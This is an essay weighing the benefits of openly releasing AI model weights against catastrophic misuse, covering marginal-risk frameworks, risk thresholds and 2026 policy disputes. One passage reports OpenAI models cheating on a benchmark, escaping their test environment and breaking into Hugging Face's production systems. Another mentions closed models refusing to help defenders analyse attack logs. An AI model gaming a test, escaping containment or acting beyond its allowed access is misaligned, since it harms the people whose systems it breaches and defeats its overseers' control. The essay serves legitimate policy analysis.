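# When Should AI Model Weights Be Released Openly? Benefits, Catastrophic Misuse and the Limits of Acceptable Risk

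## What open release is and why it is hard to decide

A trained AI language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what output the model produces from a given input, such as a typed question. The developer sets the weights through training, in which computers process huge quantities of text and other examples and gradually adjust the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but the finished file is easy to copy. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

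Some developers keep a model's weights to themselves, while others publish them. Publication has substantial benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists outside scrutiny of models, easier research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power over AI, including to developing regions that would otherwise have little part in building it. (Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own models, wrote the framework jointly.) But the same weights can also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network, and nobody can take them back once they are published. When is a developer justified in publishing despite these risks?

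For most models the decision is easy. A small or outdated model gives attackers little they don't already have, and even critics of open release don't object to releasing one. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its Claude models. In the company's July 2026 statement on the subject, he wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". The decision is hard for models whose abilities in fields such as biology and hacking come close to those of the best models.

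### Hosted, open-weight and fully open models

With a hosted model, the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send inputs and receive outputs. Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models work this way.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are examples. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so others can study how it was made and, with enough computing power, repeat the work. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture, Lambert (2026) calls OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, fully open. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in between because Nvidia publishes much of their training data but not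 all of it.

Few downloadable AI models are open source, although people often use the term for all of them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, and found that none included the account of training data that the definition requires. The distinction matters more for the benefits of openness than for its dangers, because a scientist needs the data and code to reproduce a result, while an attacker usually needs only the weights. Publishing the weights is therefore the decision with the gravest consequences.

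Developers also have options between hosting a model and publishing it. *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, covers two of them, structured access and staged release. Structured access means that people use a model under the provider's control, for example through a hosted service or as vetted researchers. Staged release means that the developer widens access in steps, with checks between them, before publishing any weights, so that there is time to find problems while the developer can still act on them.

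### What the developer loses

Suppose a developer hosts its model and notices a customer asking for help with malware. It can read the requests, close the account, retrain the model or tighten the filters around it. As a last resort, it can switch the model off for everyone. Once the weights are public, the developer can't use any of these measures against someone running a private copy.

Once a model's weights are released, the developer can no longer monitor how it is used, because users can run it on their own computers or on rented ones. Many have good reasons to do so. A hospital or a bank, for example, can process confidential records without sending them to an outside company. The same privacy also hides people who use the model to write malware, and NTIA treats both effects as consequences of the same property. Account bans also become ineffective, since a person with a private copy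 does not need an account. The developer can still offer updates, but Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to install it, whereas a host can roll out a fix to all its users at once. Anyone who prefers the flawed version of an open-weight model can keep using it.

Recall is the last of these means, and the developer loses it completely. A website that distributes models can delete a file, but users who have already downloaded it can pass it on by other routes. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users exchange pieces of a file directly and no single party controls the supply. Supporters of open release do not dispute this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of July 24, 2026, acknowledges that released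 weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse".

Users can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it a little further on data they choose, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A university might do this to adapt the model to a language the developer neglected, but an attacker can use the same method to remove the model's trained refusals of dangerous requests. Only one person needs to remove them, because that person can then share the altered copy with everyone else.

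Hosted and open models differ mostly in degree of control, except that a provider can shut down a hosted model and no one can recall a published one. Users regularly get around hosted models' safeguards with cleverly worded requests, and some providers allow fine-tuning through their API, which offers another way around them. The largest open-weight models take substantial hardware and expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to come mainly from well-resourced actors. NTIA adds that legal measures such as takedown requests are more effective against big, heavily used models, because these tend to run in commercial data centers.

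### A decision that runs one way

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. On October 23, 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI offered its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a hosted service and promised to publish the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). During those twelve days, Moonshot could watch how people used the model, and it could have changed the model, postponed publication or dropped the plan. The company said it removed hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot then published on schedule. If that precaution proves inadequate, neither Moonshot nor any government can fix the copies people have already downloaded.

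A developer has some reason to wait, because it can publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are published. This reason is stronger the more the developer expects to learn in the meantime. But delay withholds the model's benefits from everyone who would have used it, and it protects no one if another company publishes an equally capable model next month.

NTIA observed that most research on model capabilities studies models that have already been released. Developers can learn little about the next model from this research, and evidence strong enough to justify withholding weights might emerge only after release. Hosting the model first helps because the developer can gather evidence while it can still withdraw the model, but hosting doesn't show what people will do with a copy that nobody monitors.

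### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause mass casualties or very large damage, chiefly through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Two American states have recently set numerical thresholds for such harm. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the state's 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states use the same definition.

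These figures are a useful reference point, but the legal category differs from catastrophic misuse. The laws also cover a model that evades its developer's control, which may involve no malicious person. They exclude damage that accumulates across separate incidents, so a thousand frauds of $2 million each would not qualify, even though they would cost $2 billion in total. More importantly, the figures are only minimums. An explosion that kills 60 people and an engineered pandemic that kills 60 million both exceed them. Anyone who compares the harms of a release with its benefits has to consider how far above the minimum the harm might go.

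According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model made no material contribution. These exceptions reflect the idea of marginal risk, which runs through the whole debate. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools, and the baseline is the state of the world against which one measures it. If a textbook explains how to grow a bacterium as well as a model does, the marginal risk of the model's explanation is close to zero. NTIA adopted this approach but warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more.

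A risk threshold is the probability and severity of harm beyond which an activity is unacceptable, such as a given yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a refusal to release, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Risk is what people care about, but a capability threshold is far easier to check because testers can measure what a model does. The probability of an attack also depends on who wants to carry one out and how well society can defend itself.

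### The dispute of 2026

Until July 2026, mainly specialists discussed these questions. On July 17 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said that it performed nearly as well as Anthropic's leading model, Fable (Reuters, *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*, 2026). Within days there were reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies responded on July 24 with the industry letter, which asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. On July 27 Moonshot published K3's weights, making it the largest open-weight model yet released (Feng, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, 2026). Amodei replied to the letter that day, rejecting a ban and asking instead for mandatory safety tests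 of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. By August 2 the letter had 235 signatories, not including Anthropic (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Washington considered a ban and decided against it, but the models kept improving. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

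Both sides had a commercial interest in the argument. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from rules that burden its open competitors. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud services or software, and free models create demand for those products. Both sides' claims therefore deserve close examination, though these interests don't show that either side is wrong.

Four positions on the underlying question are worth separating:

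- **Release unless added risk is shown.** Developers should be free to publish weights unless someone produces good evidence that a particular release adds materially to what attackers can already do.
- **Refuse above a limit.** No one should publish a model whose risk of catastrophe exceeds a fixed risk threshold, however large the benefits.
- **Weigh all expected gains and losses.** Whoever decides should set the benefits against the expected harm, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability and summed over the possibilities, and should publish if the benefits are greater.
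- **Treat access as a matter of development and fairness.** Countries and communities that cannot build leading models have a claim to use and adapt them, and a refusal to publish must be one that can be justified to them.

These positions can be combined. A person could accept a fixed limit for biological weapons, where a single failure might kill millions, and weigh gains against losses for everything else. Someone whose main concern is fairness might also accept a limit, but would want poorer countries to have a say in setting it.

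## Release unless added risk is shown

People who want openness as the default put the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop a release, whether a government or a critic inside the company. They argue that withholding weights forfeits large benefits, and that people overestimate the danger of a new model when they judge it in isolation.

### What openness brings

The economic benefit comes from sharing the cost of training. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a company that downloads a finished model can build products on it without paying that cost. The signatories of the July 2026 industry letter, hosted on Microsoft's website, expect this to create competition among cloud providers, chipmakers and application developers as well as among model developers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024),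 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, think open models will do little to reduce the dominance of a few suppliers in chips and computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the overall effect on competition as an open question.

The benefit to research is easier to establish. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's output from its internal workings, often need the weights. Other scientists need a downloaded copy that never changes, because companies regularly retire their hosted models, and nobody can then repeat experiments done on them. Some studies also need a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2022 project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech. Outside auditors can use the weights to check a developer's claims directly. But weights don't reveal what was in the training data, so they are of limited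 use for tracing the origin of a bias, and releasing them doesn't guarantee that anyone will inspect the model.

Organisations that use AI care most about privacy and control. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to rely on a provider's promise to protect its data, and it can decide how the model behaves. With a closed model, the developer alone decides this for every user, much as a social media company sets the rules for its platform. By August 2025, users of open-weight models had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Without open weights, countries that can't build leading models would depend on a few foreign companies.

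Variety among models can also make society safer. If thousands of applications rely on one model, a single flaw can break them all at once, and Kapoor and colleagues expect customised open models to fail in more varied ways. But Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in one popular open model can spread to everything built on it. This benefit therefore depends on several strong open models being widely used.

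### Six steps for judging added risk

Kapoor and colleagues also proposed the framework that most later work on marginal risk builds on or disputes. They adapted the six-step framework from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. They applied it to the case of an attacker who uses a model to search software for security flaws.

1. Identify the threat. Analysts name the misuse, the people who might attempt it and the resources those people have. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states. Writing malware is a different threat and needs its own analysis, although people often lump the two together as "cyber risk".
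2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. They also had a built-in advantage, since an attacker needs one usable flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. They run the same search tools on their own software, and some pay outsiders to report what they find.
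4. Look for evidence of added risk. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded at this with an open-weight model. They also doubted that hosting would help much, because security staff search for flaws as part of their job and a provider can't easily tell them from criminals.
5. Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk. Defenders can use the same models. Researchers had already used language models to make a popular fuzzer test more code, and Google had added them to its malware-scanning service, VirusTotal.
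6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would spend money on using them. It also assumed that more capable models would not upset the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time, but answers to the later steps become outdated quickly. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped from a test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. This was a test that went wrong, not misuse of a downloaded model, but anyone repeating step four today could not attribute missing evidence to models' lack of ability.

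The framework doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people, which had already harmed victims, and found a considerable marginal risk. Users had tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, and people without technical skill could then use the tuned versions. Many such models ran on a phone or laptop.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published analyses of misuse against their six steps and judged six of them incomplete. They said that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but that it doesn't by itself show that open models add risk. They also said that their framework is not a full rule for deciding on releases, because it doesn't include a way to weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Moving from "no one has shown added risk" to "publish" therefore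 requires a further premise about who bears the burden of proof, which the framework doesn't include.

### The American government's advice in 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a report on AI models with widely available weights. After collecting 332 public comments, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

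NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models and be ready to act. Officials would support research and, if appropriate, compel audits. They would also track the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it, now often called the capability lag. Knowing the lag helps officials use the best closed models to anticipate what anyone will be able to download some months later. If the warning signs were serious enough, the government could restrict access to weights.

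NTIA's report stated that no model of the time, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons beyond what the internet already offered. That judgement was about the models of mid-2024, so it can't justify releasing a model in 2026. The report's advice to monitor has lasted better. NTIA left developers free to publish on the understanding that someone would be monitoring, so a government that allows publication without monitoring isn't following its advice.

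### How much evidence a restriction needs

By the summer of 2025, some American companies were settling on a compromise in which they published models somewhat behind the best and kept the best closed. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss two days before it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a hosted model. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues against this compromise and warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses must rent their most important tools from a few companies.

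The commentary mainly argues that restrictions are justified only where confidence in the estimated probability and severity of harm passes some minimum and no less burdensome measure would work. Nobody would ration electricity or the web because of a conjecture. Precautionary rules also discourage open models most, even when they apply to all models, because a company that controls every copy of its model can comply with licensing and liability rules much more easily than one that controls none. Finally, many parties besides the developer can stop an attack. Banks can block payments, software companies can repair flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.

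The commentary accepts limits on technology with no plausible lawful use and, if necessary, a legal duty to have outsiders test the most advanced models before release. Without that duty, a developer could meet the standard of "no added risk shown" simply by not testing. The duty also brings the two camps closer, since Amodei, who also wants mandatory testing, says in Anthropic's reply to the letter that tests should settle whether open models are riskier. If the tests are inconclusive, however, AI Frontiers would permit release, whereas a more cautious reader would wait for better evidence.

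The evidential argument also has a gap, because low confidence in an estimate is not the same as a low probability. If experts put the yearly chance of a disaster anywhere between one in a million and one in fifty, a rule of disregarding their estimates until they improve amounts to assuming the lower figure. A supporter of openness can answer that the opposite rule is no better, because someone can always imagine an outcome bad enough to block any general-purpose technology. Both arguments have force, and the choice between them depends on which mistake would be worse. When AI Frontiers published its argument, it could also say that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages, but that claim needs fresh evidence with every generation of models.

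The industry letter brought the argument to Washington in July 2026. Its signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they argue that closed models can also fail or be misused where outsiders can't see it, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They add that defenders need models as good as the attackers' own. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the attack logs, so the company turned to open models that it could run itself. The incident shows how a filter that can't tell defenders from attackers stops both, though one incident doesn't show which side gains more overall. Amodei agrees with the signatories about access and customer control, and about competition for at least some uses. He rejects the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and expects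 biology in particular to favour attackers.

The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard is reasonable for fraud, since a rule made after the first cases can still prevent many later ones. It works badly for an engineered pandemic, because the first demonstrated harm could be catastrophic.

Axios observes that a company's business model helps predict its view of open weights. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to lobby for open models as a means of defence. Later signatories included Uber and Spotify, which mostly buy AI and would like it to be cheap. Google and OpenAI fit the pattern less well, since both signed even though they sell mostly closed models and cheap open ones could cut into their margins. The number of signatures is weak evidence about safety, because most of these companies would benefit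 from open models even if the models were dangerous.

### Added compared with what?

Under this position, the decision to release a model depends on how much risk it adds, which depends on the baseline. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task because they have the model. In a hypothetical test, volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for one step in making a weapon. Of these volunteers, 5% succeed with web search alone, 19% with the best open-weight model already available, and 20% with the new model. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points measured against web search but one point measured against the existing model, so the same test could justify either withholding or releasing it.

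*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper by Alaga and Chen, calls these two comparisons pre-AI and post-AI baselines. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. Both are useful. A pre-AI baseline shows how much danger AI has brought so far, and a post-AI baseline shows what the next release would change. NTIA chose the post-AI baseline for decisions about restricting weights because nobody can withdraw the models already released. A fair assessment must measure benefits against the same baseline, though. If a new model adds little risk because people can already download something similar, it adds little benefit for the same reason.

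Developers are tempted to compare themselves with their least careful rival. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, referred explicitly or implicitly to such comparisons. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another company released a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, OpenAI had to announce the change, remain more protective than the other company and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could not persuade a regulator to loosen its safety rules by arguing that a competitor had more passenger deaths.

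The comparison assumes that a second dangerous model adds no risk once the first is available. For misuse, Williams and colleagues show that this holds only if attackers know about the first model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt that all three conditions usually hold. A fair baseline is what an attacker can actually obtain and use. An obscure model that needs a rack of expensive chips is a poor substitute for a famous one that runs on a desktop computer. A closed model of equal ability isn't an equal baseline either if its provider catches most abuse, but that can't be assumed, and Kapoor and colleagues insist on checking how well hosted safeguards work.

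*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies measure a model's added risk against a baseline that includes the dangerous systems they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Small increases add up

Even an accurate post-AI baseline is flawed because it rises as new models add risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year and that reviewers treat any increase below 0.5 percentage points as minor. If ten open-weight models then appear and each adds 0.2 points, reviewers would treat every increase as minor, even though together they raise the probability to 3% a year.

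| Release | Yearly probability afterwards | Added beside the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 3rd | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 5th | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 10th | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

Reviewers who compare each model only with the one before would approve all ten, while those who measure from the original level of risk would object at the third. By the tenth release, the yearly probability of an attack has tripled to 3%. Over ten years at that level, the chance of at least one attack would be about 26%, compared with about 10% at the original level. Percentage increases make later releases seem milder even as the total risk grows, since the first release raises the risk by a fifth and the tenth by only about 7%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends absolute figures for this kind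 of reason, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice of comparing each open release with the last "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Tse and colleagues also accept that this practice is a problem, even though Z.AI has a stake in open release.

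One reply from supporters of the default is that the risks of successive releases don't simply add up. An attacker needs only one good model, so a tenth model that merely matches the ninth adds almost no risk. They say the example depends on the false assumption that every release offers something new. This is a good answer to anyone who just counts models, but it is weaker when each model is better than the last, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro little more than three months after Kimi K3.

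Another reply is that defences also improve. If they cut the yearly probability by 0.2 percentage points between releases, it never rises above 1.2%. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 says stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models advance, and open models can contribute to those defences. But someone has to show that this is happening. Tse and colleagues say the outcome depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers. The answer for software, which a company can patch in days, may not hold for vaccines.

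Supporters can also argue that the moving baseline is the right one for the decision at hand. Blocking the tenth release would leave the first nine in circulation, so it would lower the probability only from 3% to 2.8% and forfeit all the good the tenth model could do. That seems harsh on its developer, since others created the remaining risk. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, as Williams and colleagues note, because catastrophes are rare and leave little data. This argument is persuasive for a single developer making a single choice. A government rule, however, would cover all ten releases, so its effect would be the full two percentage points.

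The most promising reply is that reviewers could keep comparing models, but against a baseline fixed at a set date. They would report the running total of added risk beside each new increase and periodically ask, as Tse and colleagues recommend, whether the total has changed what they should allow. This would account for accumulated risk, but someone would also have to set a limit on the total, which comparisons between models cannot determine. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* argues that companies or regulators must set this limit before they assess marginal risk at all.

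## Refuse release above a limit of acceptable risk

Some people would set the limit before looking at any particular model, then refuse to publish any model that exceeds it, however useful. Their main concern is for the people a mistake would harm. Someone who dies in an engineered pandemic never agreed to that risk so that others could have cheaper software, and no benefit to others can compensate them.

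A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model wants to conclude that the model's risk is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that choosing a limit in advance makes such motivated reasoning harder. Companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, but they rarely state what it is.

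Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually apply the limit to marginal risk. Because small increases add up, their running total also needs a limit.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen AI companies accepted the principle at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Their agreement, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from its models would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies promised to go ahead with a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep it there. The agreement makes no exception for very useful models.

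Meta, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, which now calls itself Z.AI, were among the sixteen original signatories. All three have published model weights, so closed developers aren't the only ones that accept the principle. Moonshot was not among the sixteen, although the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

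The promise is stricter for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A hosted model may stay below a risk threshold because its provider filters requests and bans abusers. Those measures no longer apply once the developer publishes the weights, so the same model may then exceed the threshold.

But the commitments are voluntary and contain no figures. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and may define them by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. One company could publish a model that another would withhold, and both could claim to have kept the promise. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would prevent this inconsistency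 if governments gave them definite values.

### Amodei's call for testing

In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. This danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. He also worries that powerful models may help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, or may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights can increase these risks.

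He still opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. Attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping any attacks. He would instead restrict sales of advanced chips to China, require safety testing, and act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

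The tests would check for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would need China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, because China also has an interest in preventing them.

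He argues from biology that the tests should come first. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials. Defending a population takes years even when things go well, as he illustrates with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. If he is right that defence is so much slower than attack, nobody can rely on correcting a mistaken release afterwards.

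Amodei doesn't say how much risk would be too much, or what should happen when a model fails a test. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, so he presumably thinks a bad enough result should stop a release until the developer has dealt with the problem. But testing becomes a limit only when someone decides which results would block publication. A company or official who decides after seeing the results is open to the motivated reasoning that a limit should prevent.

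Vagueness also makes it easier to suspect Anthropic's motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. A published limit that applied equally to open and closed models would weaken this charge. Open developers would still find the limit harder to meet, since they can't lower the risk by monitoring users. That wouldn't prove the limit was biased, because developers do lose control over how a model is used once they release its weights.

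### Nuclear limits in Britain

Nuclear regulators have long had to decide how much risk from a useful activity is too much. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE (1988) did so, and later extended the approach to every industry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British reactors, uses it in the draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Consultation on the draft closed on September 18, and ONR expected the final version in December (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

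Under the framework, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". For workers, the upper boundary is 1 in 1,000 a year and the lower boundary is the same.

Between the boundaries, an operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If a new valve would cost £1.2 million and prevent harm worth £1 million, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would let the operator refuse it. Under this test the operator must install it, because the cost is only slightly higher than the benefit. ONR does not consider whether a company can afford a measure.

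A similar duty for AI developers would require more than staying under a limit. If a developer could cheaply lower the risk by leaving dangerous biology papers out of the training data, it would have to do so even if its model was already under the limit.

An old reactor that exceeds ONR's upper boundary may keep running if its operator can show that there is no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk further in the short term. Inspectors should then look for a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible and, if there isn't one, consider closing the plant. The draft also allows periods of heightened risk, for example during a difficult repair, but the operator should have considered how to reverse the situation if something goes wrong.

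This leniency makes sense for a machine that the operator can repair or turn off. A developer can't recall published weights or promise to make them safer within two years. Anyone who applies the nuclear figures to open-weight models should therefore leave out these exceptions.

Risk regulation can also be too cautious. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found that the duty to reduce risk sometimes worked as "a ratchet", with regulators and operators pursuing ever lower risks even when the benefits were negligible, and neglecting what was reasonably practicable. According to UK Parliament records, ministers have promised an independent panel on how regulators and industry should interpret the framework.

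### How regulators choose the numbers

Koessler and colleagues reviewed several industries and found three main ways of choosing an acceptable level of risk. Some regulators look at the risks people already accept from daily activities, such as driving, or from a rival technology. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, compared nuclear power with coal. Several influences often shape the chosen level. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation traces its accident targets to arguments at public inquiries and to government statements about the relative risks of different activities.

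Most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Many now use the same figure for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million a year. Britain's spaceflight regulator likewise keeps its tolerance for risk in line with that of other dangerous industries, according to the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*.

Copying an existing limit is quick and treats industries consistently, but it doesn't settle which limit to use when they differ. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. A regulator copying a limit for AI could therefore cite a respectable precedent for either of two figures 100,000 times apart.

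The third way is to compare harms and benefits systematically. Few regulators have tried this, but shipping regulators did. They took aviation as their model because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record. Using company revenue as the measure of benefit, they calculated aviation's benefit per death and applied the same ratio to ships.

Koessler and colleagues think AI may need an analysis of this kind, since no other industry offers comparable benefits. They add that revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits because it may not reflect scientific advances. Revenue is an even worse measure for open-weight models, because a hospital that downloads a free model may gain a great deal from it while the developer earns nothing.

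### Why people accept some risks and not others

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to infer acceptable risk from people's behaviour in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He compared death rates from activities such as driving, flying and hunting with estimates of their benefits. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with similar benefits, and much more risk when the benefits are larger.

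A business chooses to install an open-weight model, but the victims of an attack planned with it had no such choice and may never have heard of the model. On Starr's reasoning, catastrophic misuse is therefore closer to involuntary risks such as pollution or a dam failure than to voluntary ones such as mountaineering. The British limits follow a similar pattern with a much smaller gap, since workers, who choose their jobs and are paid for them, may face ten times the risk of the public.

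Starr's method assumes that people have had the chance to reach a balance they find acceptable. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The respondents generally thought current risks were too high, which suggests that people can put up with a risk without approving of it. As Starr had supposed, the respondents would accept more risk from more beneficial activities. Their judgements also depended on qualities of the risk, including whether people chose it, whether it was familiar, whether it could kill many people at once and how much dread it inspired.

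An engineered pandemic does badly on all of these counts. The study therefore explains why a figure from road safety may be too lenient for biological weapons, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. But seventy-six members of an American civic group can't set a limit for the world, and surveys about AI itself are better evidence of what the public wants.

It is harder to decide whether dread should affect policy. Fear of a vivid danger can push people towards a less vivid one that kills more of them, as when a country closes nuclear reactors and burns coal instead. But people have good reason to avoid much of what they dread, including loss of control and harm that might not stop. A regulator could take those features into account without letting the strength of public fear set the limit.

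Who receives the benefits also matters. In their later book, *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff and colleagues argue that people accept options, which combine risks with benefits and costs, rather than risks in isolation. A town's residents may accept a chemical plant that employs them and reject an identical one whose profits and jobs go elsewhere. An open-weight model exposes people all over the world to any danger it brings. Those who can use it get something in return, and a limit that seems fair to them may seem unfair to people without computers or reliable electricity. But free access spreads the benefits more widely than a costly hosted service does, so this argument can support release as well as refusal.

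### Aversion to large accidents

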